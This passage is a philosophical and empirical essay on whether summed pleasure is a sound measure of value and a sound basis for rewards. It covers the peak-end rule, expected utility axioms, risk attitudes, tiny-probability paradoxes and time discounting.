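Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would choose extra pain. In one trial, 32 people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter gradually warmed the water to 15°C without telling them. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one. Among the 21 people whose pain dropped by at least two points on a 14-point scale during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. Most participants correctly answered a question about how long the trials had lasted, so they hadn't simply forgotten the durations.

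Listeners showed a similar preference with unpleasant sounds. They tended to choose ten seconds at 78 decibels followed by four seconds at 66 decibels over the ten seconds alone. This pattern did not change over ten decisions, five of which were between a long sound and a short one.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the physician left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale) and afterwards rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9).

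The trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water study that people remember more pain as less. The longer procedures took 27.6 minutes on average and the standard ones 26.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average pain was 3.5 and 3.7 respectively, which multiplied by the average durations gives totals of about 97 and 99, so the group with the better memories did not have measurably more pain in total. The extra time can only have added to the total pain of each patient who went through it, but the differences between patients were large enough to hide the increase.

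The effect on later behaviour was also modest. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the patients given the longer procedure had another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. This difference was statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they needed this one and what it found. After adjustment, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the longer procedure (confidence interval 2% to 96%).

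Later research mostly supports the peak-end rule for short episodes. *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), found that the peak-end effect was large, and stronger than the effects of an episode's duration, its beginning or its least intense moment. But the average also helps to predict what people remember. In the randomised trial, the average pain over the whole procedure correlated with the later rating at 0.56, against 0.44 for the peak and 0.33 for the final minutes. Similarly, *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that the average, the peak and the end of a demanding mental task each helped to predict what people remembered, but the total did not. In the table above, the average ranks the two procedures in the same order as the peak-end rule. For someone who relies on memory to measure total pleasure, the neglect of duration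 is therefore a more serious problem than the particular formula for the peak and the end.

People may evaluate longer periods differently. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews earlier findings that the peak and the end of an event lose their influence somewhere between three and seven weeks afterward, as people rely more on general knowledge about it. It also describes research with three national samples in which the average of people's feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, best predicted how they evaluated a day. They largely ignored how the day had ended. Because all days are about equally long, this average ranks them in almost the same order as the integral. The evidence that people fail to integrate comes mainly from intense episodes of different lengths.

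### Whether memory is a better guide to value

These experiments show that ranking experiences by memory can give a different result from ranking them by the integral. To call the cold-water choice a mistake, we need a reason to prefer the integral. Kahneman and colleagues' reason is that the choice conflicts with a principle people themselves accept. In other experiments, people who compared a short and a long profile side by side almost always preferred the one with less pain, although most had implicitly followed the peak-end rule when they judged profiles one at a time. People also agree that duration matters once someone draws their attention to it.

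Kahneman and colleagues also describe a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between them. It still seems to matter which toaster he uses, but it would not if only remembered pain counted.

Kahneman later became less confident. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, quotes a 2018 interview in which Kahneman said that people want to be satisfied with their lives, and with the story they tell about them, more than to be happy from moment to moment. Mitrouchev considers using remembered utility as the standard instead. He imagines a patient who has had both a short and a long colonoscopy and must repeat one of them. The short one scores better on the integral, but the patient remembers the long one as less unpleasant. Mitrouchev suggests that it may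 be better to go by the memory, because that is what matters to the patient.

How far a hedonist can agree depends on why the memory matters. If it matters because of how remembering feels, the integral includes it, provided that we integrate for long enough. In the table, the long procedure adds 4 units of pain. If the milder memory spares the patient 6 units of dread before the next appointment, the long procedure is better by 2 units overall. Bentham would have counted the relief under fecundity and purity. But a hedonist can't accept that a good memory makes a life better even when nobody feels anything because of it. That view treats satisfaction with one's life as good in itself. The interview is evidence that people want such satisfaction, but a hedonist can accept that people want things other than pleasure.

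Extra pain may also lead to better health if it makes patients more willing to come back for screening. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, accepts this as a benefit but argues that doctors who prolong a procedure without telling patients why fail to respect their autonomy. Telling them might make the effect disappear. Armitage also says the trial's return rates were significantly higher, but doesn't mention that the difference was significant only after adjustment, so the benefit is less certain than he assumes.

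Neglecting duration does the most harm when an episode mixes pleasure and pain. Ten minutes of pleasure followed by fifty minutes of discomfort are good overall only if the average rescaled intensity of the pleasure is more than five times that of the discomfort. Someone who ignores duration may approve of the episode when the pleasure is only twice as intense. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that neglecting duration helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction.

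It also affects how to collect data for a reward. *Measuring Experienced Utility in the Context of Health Economic Evaluation* includes ratings of the peak and the end among possible measures of experienced utility, but warns that they omit less striking parts of the experience that still matter. A designer who used such ratings as the value of an episode would reward the long procedure over the short one. Kahneman and colleagues recommend asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. Multiplying the two answers gives a total that accounts for duration.

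### Order and the shape of a life

Even someone who knew exactly how pleasant every moment of a life was might deny that the sum measures how good the life is. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher J. David Velleman compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success with one that begins well and goes downhill. Suppose the first life has four equally long stages with intensities of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the second has the same intensities in reverse order. Both total 20, but many people would say that the first life is better.

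Velleman explains this by arguing that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, not by giving later years more weight. Ten unhappy years of marriage may seem wasted if they end in divorce and a happy second marriage, but worthwhile if the couple work through their troubles and become happy together. Both lives contain ten bad years followed by good ones. If Velleman is right, the replacement axiom is false, because the contribution of the bad years depends on what comes after them.

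Skyrms and Narens give a Benthamite reply to objections about order. We may prefer the appetiser before the main course and the main course before dessert, but changing the order also changes how much we enjoy each course, and the integral reflects this. The order of events can therefore matter a great deal even if the order of intensities does not.

Mitrouchev is not satisfied with this reply. In his example, John enjoys a football game at 6 and the beer afterwards at 7, for a total of 13. If he has the beer first, he enjoys it at 5 and the game at −3, because he is running on a full stomach, and the total is 2. Mitrouchev concludes that separability is plausible only for episodes far enough apart in time not to affect each other. But drinking the beer first changes the intensities, and the integral ranks the two afternoons correctly. In a counterexample, a 6 followed by a 7 would have to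 differ in value from a 7 followed by a 6.

According to Mitrouchev, Kahneman tested that case with a thought experiment. Someone unexpectedly wins $500, then $10,000, and then suddenly dies. This order seems better than the reverse, because the smaller prize is more enjoyable before the larger one. But if we know only that a person had two pleasures just before dying, one much greater than the other, Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which came first. Mitrouchev objects that the death adds nothing, since what matters is how much the person enjoyed the prizes while alive. That seems right, but the death only rules out later memories, and the question about the two pleasures is the same without it.

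The Benthamite reply also answers part of Velleman's objection. In real lives, people who are doing better than before often feel hope and pride, and people in decline often feel regret. If these feelings raise the improving life to 2, 5, 7 and 9, its total is 23, which is higher than the other life's. Velleman can then stipulate that the two totals are equal even with all such feelings included. Anyone who still prefers the improving life must value something other than how its moments feel, such as achievement or a meaningful story. A hedonist will reject that preference. Someone who shares it can still assign a number to each whole life, but cannot get that number by integrating pleasure.

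The reply makes it harder to write down rewards in advance. A designer cannot give John's beer a fixed reward of 7, because the beer's value depends on what he has just done, or at least on his present state, including his thirst and tiredness.

It is also hard to say where an episode ends. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of a safari in Kenya together with the later evenings of slides and stories. We need only the intensity at each moment, whatever caused it, to find the total for any period. But finding out what the safari was worth requires comparing the person's life with what it would have been without the trip, including the anticipation beforehand and anything given up to pay for it. Suppose the two weeks in Kenya total 70, the anticipation and the stories add 15, and a year of worry about the debt takes away 40. The safari is then worth 45 more than staying at home, if staying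 at home would have been neutral.

The replacement axiom allows us to swap one profile for another while the rest of the life stays fixed, but few real choices leave the rest unchanged. Comparing whole lives avoids having to decide where each episode stops, but it depends more heavily on the assumption that a given rating stands for the same intensity throughout a life. Kahneman and colleagues concede that this assumption is likely to fail when we compare a person's experiences as a baby with their experiences as an adult.

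## Weighing pleasures by their probability

Option A has a 50% chance of giving 12 units of pleasure, where a unit is an hour at intensity 1. We multiplied 12 by 0.5 and said that A was worth 6. Nothing so far justifies that step, because the theorems about adding up pleasure over time apply only to episodes that are sure to happen.

Suppose a person can have either 10 units of pleasure for certain or a 50% chance of 24 units and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected pleasure is 0.5 × 24 = 12, so the reward formula ranks it above the certain 10. One argument for averaging is that the gamble usually yields more pleasure when repeated. Someone who takes it a hundred times can expect about 1,200 units, compared with 1,000 from the safe option, and has only about a 4% chance of getting less than 1,000. But a person who takes it once has a 50% chance of getting nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's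 theorem gives a reason to average even in a single case, although the quantity to be averaged may not be pleasure.

### The four axioms

Suppose that, for some person, a concert is better than a swim, and a swim is better than a walk. We write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. As before, ≽ means "at least as good as".

Completeness requires that, for any lotteries A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The person must be able to compare a guaranteed swim with, for example, a 60% chance of the concert and a 40% chance of the walk. They may find the two equally good, which Bowling and colleagues distinguish from having no preference at all.

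Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. If the concert is at least as good as the swim and the swim is at least as good as the walk, the concert must be at least as good as the walk.

Independence requires that A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above 0. Suppose one coin gives the concert on heads, another gives the swim on heads, and both give the walk on tails. If the coins are equally likely to land heads, the first must be better, because the concert is better than the swim. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares the axiom to a cancellation law in algebra, since we can strike out what the two lotteries share.

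Independence resembles the replacement axiom for episodes, but it is easier to defend because only one of the possible outcomes will happen. The walk on tails therefore cannot change what the concert on heads is like, whereas a morning can change what an afternoon means, because the same person lives through both.

Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C is as good as B. For example, some gamble between the concert and the walk must be as good as a guaranteed swim. Someone who would refuse any risk of torture, however small, in exchange for a better evening violates this axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues identify continuity as the axiom that makes a single number sufficient.

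According to the theorem, a ranking meets all four axioms if and only if we can give each history a number u, called its utility, such that

A ≽ B exactly when E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)]

E stands for expectation, as in the reward formula, and the utilities form an interval scale.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains where the multiplication comes from. We give the concert a utility of 1 and the walk a utility of 0. The utility of anything in between is its break-even probability. If the swim is exactly as good as a 70% chance of the concert and a 30% chance of the walk, its utility is 0.7. Suppose a picnic's utility, found the same way, is 0.4.

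Suppose a coin toss decides between the swim and the picnic. Independence allows us to replace each prize with the lottery that is just as good. The person then has a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55 chance of the concert and otherwise gets the walk, so the utility of the coin toss is 0.55, the average of 0.7 and 0.4. We multiply utilities by probabilities because each utility is itself a probability of getting the concert, and the chance of getting a particular lottery and then winning the concert in it is the product of the two probabilities.

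The method also covers histories better than the concert or worse than the walk. If the concert is exactly as good as a 50% chance of a festival and a 50% chance of the walk, the festival's utility is 1/0.5 = 2. If the walk is exactly as good as a 20% chance of the concert and an 80% chance of a toothache, the toothache's utility is −0.25.

Economists usually apply the theorem to a person's preferences, but a utilitarian needs to apply it to how good lotteries are. Preferences and goodness may differ if people want things that are bad for them. The philosopher John Broome argues in *The Coherence of Good* (1991), a chapter of his book *Weighing Goods*, that the relation "better than" also meets the axioms.

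### Utility and the quantity of pleasure

The theorem doesn't mention pleasure. Suppose one person ranks lotteries by expected pleasure and another ranks them by the expected square root of pleasure.

| What the person averages | 10 units for certain | 50% chance of 24 units | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 10 | 12 | The gamble |
| Square root of pleasure | 3.16 | 2.45 | The certain 10 |

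Both people meet all four axioms and choose more pleasure over less when nothing is uncertain. They disagree only about risk. The second person would take the gamble only if its prize were more than 40 units. The square root is a concave function, meaning that its graph gets less steep as it rises, so each extra unit of pleasure adds less utility than the one before.

In *Lessons from economics*, Broome quotes a similar observation that the economist Kenneth Arrow made in 1951. We could replace a person's utilities with their squares and say that the person maximises the expected square root of the new numbers. The description would be less convenient but just as accurate. Arrow concluded that the utility scale has no special ethical significance.

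To rank lotteries by expected pleasure, we therefore need a further assumption, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. It holds that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected good for that person is at least as great. For a hedonist, expected good is expected pleasure. Broome named it after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who showed in 1738 that a sum of money for certain can be better than an even chance of twice the sum. Bernoulli did not consider whether a certain benefit can be better than an even chance of twice the benefit.

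Broome thinks a certain good can plausibly be better than a gamble with the same expected goodness. Suppose the goodness of a day is proportional to the hours someone spends thinking about deep problems in philosophy. Under Bernoulli's hypothesis, one hour for certain is no better than an even chance of two hours or none, which Broome finds unattractive. He suspects that many economists accepted the hypothesis because they used the word "utility" both for a person's good and for the number in the expected utility theorem.

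A hedonist should treat the intuition about the hours with caution, because we may be imagining that the second hour would be less enjoyable than the first, or that waiting for the result would be unpleasant. Either would change the amounts of pleasure, and the hypothesis applies only once we have counted those changes.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark used this gap to criticise John Harsanyi, who had argued from the theorem that the good of a society is the sum of its members' well-being. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* sets out their objection. Any increasing function of u ranks outcomes that involve no risk in the same order as u does, and the axioms allow well-being to be one of these other functions. If it is, maximising total utility is not the same as maximising total well-being.

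Harsanyi replied that anyone who accepts the axioms for both individual and social choices already acts as a utilitarian, and that refusing to call utility "welfare" is a "camouflage operation". This misses the point of the objection, because the two people in the table make different choices and only the first maximises expected pleasure. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who would have rejected utilitarianism anyway tended to accept Sen's criticism without examining it, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

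Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity. She compares this to describing boxes in a warehouse, an example Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat. A box "twice the size" of another might be twice as tall or have twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. On this view, Harsanyi made an unclear word precise instead of confusing two clear ideas.

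That defence is less successful when the quantity is pleasure measured with time. Skyrms and Narens describe a way to measure how much more intense one pleasure is than another without using lotteries. If we accept their method, it is a real question about value whether a 50% chance of 24 units is better than 10 units for certain. Greaves could reply that time is only one of several possible measures. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list others, such as counting the smallest noticeable steps in pleasure, and point out that measuring well-being with time rules out diminishing returns to a longer life from the start.

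They also describe an indirect argument for Bernoulli's hypothesis. Harsanyi's assumptions, together with impartiality between people, imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone. Neutrality seems privileged among the possible attitudes because it is symmetrical. But a shared aversion to risk would also meet Harsanyi's assumptions, so the argument relies entirely on the appeal of symmetry. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers another defence, by Broome and Mathias Risse. He accepts that Broome and Risse identify a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds their defence normatively unconvincing.

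### Why the square root breaks the sum over time

A hedonist who adds up pleasure over time has a stronger reason to accept Bernoulli's hypothesis. The square roots of two pleasures of 10 units add up to 6.32, but the square root of their total is 4.47. Someone who still wants to use the square root therefore has to decide whether to apply it to each hour's pleasure or to the total over the whole history.

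Suppose each hour's reward is the square root of its pleasure. An hour at intensity 16 followed by a neutral hour has a return of 4, while two hours at intensity 5 have a return of 4.47. The second history ranks higher although it contains 10 units of pleasure and the first contains 16. Both histories are certain, so risk does not explain this mistake.

Applying the square root to the total gets certain histories in the right order, but the value of a pleasure then depends on how much pleasure came before it. The first 10 units add 3.16, and the next 10 add only 1.31. The choice between the gamble and the certain 10 also changes:

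- With no earlier pleasure, the person declines the gamble.
- After 8 units of earlier pleasure, the certain 10 gives √18, or 4.24. The gamble gives the average of √32 and √8, which is also 4.24, so the two are equally good.
- After more than 8 units, the person takes the gamble.

Someone who had forgotten how pleasant the morning was would have to find out before choosing, even though the choice can't affect the morning.

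Broome (1992) argues more generally in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* that if the good of a life is an aggregate of the good at each time, Bernoulli's hypothesis follows. The fifth axiom that Bowling and colleagues need for a Markov reward has a similar consequence. With a discount factor of 1, it implies that if two histories are equally likely, it doesn't matter which one we add an extra hour to. Suppose one history is an hour at intensity 10, the other is empty, and the extra hour also has intensity 10. Adding the hour to the first history gives an even chance of two hours or none, while adding it to the empty one guarantees one hour. The axiom implies that these are equally good, the same verdict that Broome found unattractive in the philosophy example.

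An undiscounted sum of rewards therefore cannot represent the choice to decline the gamble if it also ranks histories without risk by their total pleasure. An exponential function of total pleasure would allow caution without making the choice depend on past pleasure, but it multiplies the contributions of each hour instead of adding them.

### The case against independence

The square root makes a person cautious by changing how much each extra unit of pleasure is worth. *What is risk aversion* describes the common criticism that this approach fails to distinguish attitudes to goods from attitudes to risk itself. A person might think the twenty-fourth unit of pleasure is as good as the first but still decline the gamble because it could leave them with nothing.

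*Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* argues that a chance of a good may be worth more or less than the good's value multiplied by its probability. One of its examples, from Edi Karni, is a mountaineer who enjoys climbing partly because it is risky. A hedonist can account for the mountaineer by adding the pleasure of the thrill to every outcome of the climb. It is harder to account for someone who objects to risk without feeling anything about it.

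The economist Maurice Allais attacked independence in 1953 with a pair of choices between sums of money. In the version below, the prizes are units of pleasure, and the person draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First choice, riskier option | 0 | 24 | 10 |
| Second choice, safer option | 10 | 10 | 0 |
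| Second choice, riskier option | 0 | 24 | 0 |

When the prizes are large sums of money, many people choose the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. No utilities can represent this pair of preferences. If we set u(0) at 0, preferring the safer option in the first choice implies that 0.11 × u(10) is greater than 0.10 × u(24), and preferring the riskier option in the second implies that it is smaller. Someone who averages square roots takes the riskier option both times.

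In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory on which both preferences can be rational. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that improvement. For three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂)

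Here p₂ is the probability of getting the middle outcome or better, and p₃ is the probability of getting the best. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². If we use the pleasures themselves as utilities, the options in the first choice are worth 10 and 9.94 to this person, and those in the second are worth 0.12 and 0.24, which gives Allais's preferences.

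The original gamble is worth 0.25 × 24 = 6, so the cautious person declines it. Unlike the square root, this theory doesn't change the values of histories that are certain to occur. Earlier pleasure also makes no difference to the choice, because 8 extra units raise the value of both options by 8. A hedonist can therefore use Buchak's theory to combine caution with a plain sum over time. But a reward cannot represent the resulting ranking of lotteries, because the ranking violates independence and, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, any ranking by expected value satisfies independence.

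The statistician Leonard Savage reported in 1954 that he had at first made the same choices as Allais's subjects. He changed his mind after setting out the prizes by ticket, as in the table. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize whichever option the person takes, and without that column the two choices are identical.

Other defenders of independence say that the table omits disappointment. A person who takes the riskier option in the first choice and draws ticket 1 has missed a guaranteed pleasure and may be bitterly disappointed. A hedonist should count that disappointment as a pain, but it would have to be enormous to explain choosing the safe option. Without it, the riskier option has an expected pleasure of 11.3, compared with 10 for the safe option. A 1% chance of disappointment reduces 11.3 to below 10 only if the disappointment is worse than −130 units, which is 13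 times the size of the pleasure that the person missed.

Violating independence can also make a person abandon a plan. Suppose our cautious person plans to take the safer option in the first choice, and then learns that their ticket is one of the first eleven. They must now choose between a certain 10 and a 10 in 11 chance of 24. On Buchak's theory, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 24, or about 19.8, which is more than the certain 10, so they want to change their plan. They could resolve to stick to the plan, but they would then be choosing the option that now seems worse to them.

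These replies don't prove that Buchak's cautious person is irrational. But her theory is about what a person may rationally prefer, and it allows different people to have different functions r. A utilitarian who used it to rank lotteries by goodness would need a reason to choose one function, and any choice other than r(p) = p would replace the expectation in the reward formula.

### Tiny chances of vast pleasures

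Averaging pleasure causes a different problem when pleasure has no upper limit. In the St Petersburg game, which Bernoulli discussed in 1738, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player gets 2ⁿ units. Each possible number of tosses adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected pleasure, so the total is infinite. The game therefore seems better than any finite pleasure, although the player has a 7 in 8 chance of getting 8 units or fewer.

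The game doesn't contradict the theorem as Bowling and colleagues state it, because their lotteries have a finite number of outcomes. But if we include the game, continuity fails. Even a one in a billion chance of playing it would be better than a certain 10 units, so there is no break-even probability.

If we average the square roots of the prizes, the game is worth about as much as a guaranteed 5.8 units. But if the prizes are 4ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, the average is infinite again. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that we can design such a game for any utility that has no upper limit.

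The problem can arise without any infinite expectations. Suppose a person has a certain 10 units and can make a series of swaps. Each swap makes the prize ten times as large and multiplies the chance of getting it by 0.99. Every swap looks worthwhile, but after a thousand of them the person has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of 10¹⁰⁰¹ units and otherwise gets nothing. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a series like this in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They argue that any theory has to accept one of three unpalatable conclusions:

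- We should give up a certain good, however great, for a tiny enough chance of something vastly better. They call this recklessness.
- It can be right to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. They call this timidity.
- Transitivity is false, so the final lottery can be worse than the first even though every swap was an improvement.

Expected total pleasure is reckless in this sense. Hayden Wilkinson accepts that conclusion in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) and argues that the alternatives are worse. He argues that they would make our choices depend on remote events that those choices can't affect. For example, if the value of all the pleasure in history had an upper limit, the value of a pleasure today could depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson also argues that anyone who avoids recklessness will sometimes fail to rank lotteries the way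 they know they would if they learned more.

Jeffrey Sanford Russell replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principles behind such arguments are inconsistent with the conclusion they are supposed to support. Suppose, for example, that a player of the St Petersburg game can swap their result for a new game with an entry fee of 1 unit. Whatever the first game pays is finite, so the player will want to swap once they know the result. But before the coin lands, the original game is better because it has no fee. The reckless player therefore also fails to rank the games as they know they will later.

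Russell's reply weakens Wilkinson's case, but it doesn't show that recklessness is false. The inconsistency depends on games with infinitely many outcomes. Ranking finite lotteries by expected total pleasure satisfies both principles and still favors making all thousand swaps.

One response is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. Someone who followed this rule would ignore a 1 in 20,000 risk of death each time it came up. Over 20,000 such risks, they would have a 63% chance of dying.

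Another option is to give utility an upper limit. For example, x units of pleasure could have a utility of 100x/(x + 100), which approaches 100 as x grows but never reaches it. Receiving 10 units for certain then has a utility of 9.1. The lottery at the end of the thousand swaps has a utility of less than 0.005, because no prize, however large, has a utility above 100. The St Petersburg game also has a utility of less than 100.

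This limit leads to timidity. A guaranteed 10,000 units has a utility of 99.01, while a 99% chance of any larger prize has a utility below 99, so the person would refuse to give up the guaranteed units for that chance.

The limit also prevents equal pleasures from always adding equal utility. In the example, the first 1,000 units add 90.9 to utility, and the next 1,000 add only 4.3. Any upper limit causes this problem, whatever the formula. If each hour of a pleasure adds the same positive reward r, n hours add n × r, which exceeds a limit of 100 once n is greater than 100/r. The total can stay below the limit only if some hours add less than others that feel exactly the same.

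A designer can keep a plain sum if the world limits how much pleasure is possible. If a task lasts at most 100 steps and no step is worth more than 10, no return can exceed 1,000, and a 1 in 23,000 chance of the best return is worth less than 0.05. A discount factor below 1 limits the return even when the task has no last step. With rewards of at most 10 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 1,000, but only because a pleasure 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of the same pleasure now.

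## Weighing pleasures by when they occur

In the running example, option B is worth 10 units of pleasure and option A only 6, but B comes nine days later. A discount factor of 0.9 per day is enough to put A ahead. To find the factor at which the two tie, we discount A by one day and B by ten:

6γ = 10γ¹⁰

A and B are worth the same when γ⁹ = 0.6, so γ is about 0.945. B is better when γ is 0.95, with a value of 5.99 against 5.70 for A, but A is better when γ is 0.94, with a value of 5.64 against 5.39 for B.

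A discount factor of 0.945 applies again every day, so a pleasure a year away counts for about a billionth of the same pleasure today. Someone who prefers A only because it comes sooner, and who discounts every day equally, must therefore care almost nothing about next year.

### What a discount factor claims

If γ is below 1, the later of two equally intense, long and certain pleasures is worth less just because it comes later. Economists call this pure time preference.

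Discounting money is different. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, pointed out that anyone who can lend at an interest rate r must be equally pleased with an extra £1 now and an extra £(1 + r) in a year, since they can exchange one for the other. This tells us nothing about whether they value later pleasures less. Economists relate the two kinds of discounting by a formula known as the Ramsey equation:

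r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for goods, δ is the rate of pure time preference, and g is the growth rate of consumption. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its effect on well-being. If people will be richer in future, an extra pound will add less to their well-being, which is a reason to discount the pound even if δ is zero.

In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves compares the figures different economists put into this equation. The 2007 Stern Review of the economics of climate change used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, for a total of 1.4% a year. William Nordhaus used δ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2%, for a total of 5%. Pure time preference accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between them. When rewards measure pleasure, the factor γ should not include ηg, because a pound that gives less pleasure already earns a smaller reward.

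### The case against pure time preference

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham listed propinquity, or nearness in time, separately from certainty, so on his account a delay can reduce a pleasure's value even if the pleasure is sure to come. His example of buyers who pay more to get an estate sooner is weak support for this, because getting the land earlier has advantages other than nearness itself. The buyer can invest the first rents and is less likely to die before enjoying them.

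Sidgwick thought nearness matters only because near pleasures are usually more certain. He applied the same reasoning to later generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) quotes his view that the time at which people live "cannot affect the value" of their happiness from a universal point of view, although our effects on them are less certain. In the running example, the probabilities already include the uncertainty, so Sidgwick would choose B.

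Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He seems to have been more lenient in an earlier talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), Partha Dasgupta accepts Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while his later paper was about public decisions. Sidgwick thought the personal rate should also be zero, because a toothache next year will hurt as much as one today.

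Greaves sets out several arguments for a zero rate. The most basic is impartiality: curing a person's headache can't be worth more in one year than in another if everything else about the headache is the same.

Another argument concerns a woman, Sarah, who could live either now, with 100 units of pleasure in her life, or a hundred years later, with 110. Nobody else is affected, so the later life is better for her and worse for no one. But with a discount factor of 0.99 per year, its 110 units count for only about 40, so the earlier life ranks higher.

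Discounting also has odd implications for the past. If the same factor applies in both directions, a death a thousand years ago was about 23,000 times as bad as a death now. We could avoid this by discounting only the future, but then our judgments change as time passes. Greaves gives the example of Ben, who discounts future pleasure by 60% a day but counts past pleasure in full. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday, worth 0.4 to him, over two on Wednesday, worth 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. By Wednesday he counts both days equally and wishes he had chosen two, although he has learned nothing new and could have predicted the regret.

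### Defences of a positive rate

Kenneth Arrow argued that morality allows us to favour people close to us in time, just as it allows us to favour our friends and family. Greaves reports the reply that Arrow's claim is about what we are obliged to do. We can think a stranger's pleasure is as valuable as a friend's and still deny that we must always act to produce the most value.

Arrow also thought that people alive now would have to sacrifice too much under a zero rate. He calculated that, on some plausible assumptions, they would have to save more than two-thirds of their income. Ramsey had found something similar. His rule is that the amount saved, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption, should equal the gap between the highest attainable rate of enjoyment and the present one. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. The remaining £200 gives it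 3 units of enjoyment a year, compared with a maximum of 8, and an extra pound at that level adds about 1/60 of a unit. Saving £300 satisfies the rule because 300 × 1/60 = 5, the gap between 8 and 3. Ramsey admitted that this amount of saving was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

This objection is harder to answer than the familiar one that utilitarianism asks rich people to give most of their money to the poor, because here we would be sacrificing for people who will probably be richer than we are. Defenders of a zero rate reply that the well-being gained from extra consumption may diminish faster than Arrow assumed, or that technical progress may make so much saving unnecessary.

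Discounting can produce unfair results too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model economy that depends on capital and an exhaustible resource. In this model, any positive rate of pure time preference makes optimal consumption fall towards zero in the long run, whereas with a zero rate it can rise forever.

Another defence of discounting is democratic. People discount their own future pleasures, so a government that respects their preferences should discount as well. But people may be wrong about what is good for them, and most of those who will lose out from discounting cannot vote yet.

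None of these defences shows that a later pleasure is less good. At most, they show that we need not always produce the best outcome. Someone who accepts this can keep γ at 1 and instead limit how much anyone has to give up.

### How a risk of death produces a discount factor

Suppose a person has a constant probability h of dying between one step and the next, and the steps after death contain no pleasure or pain. They live to experience the third step only if they survive twice, which has probability (1 − h)². Their expected pleasure, without any time preference, is

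r₁ + (1 − h)r₂ + (1 − h)²r₃ + …

If a person has a probability h of dying at each step, their expected total pleasure is given by the reward formula with γ = 1 − h. The powers of γ are the probabilities that the person is still alive at each step, and a pleasure at the third step counts as much as one at the first if the person lives to feel it. The same calculation works for a civilisation that might become extinct. A 0.1% chance of extinction each year leaves about a 90% chance of surviving a century.

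A and B would tie only if the person had a 5.5% chance of dying each day, and so could expect to live about 18 days. If their risk of death is 1% a year, the wait reduces the value of B from 10 to about 9.997. Mortality can therefore justify a discount factor slightly below 1, but it justifies choosing A only for someone close to death.

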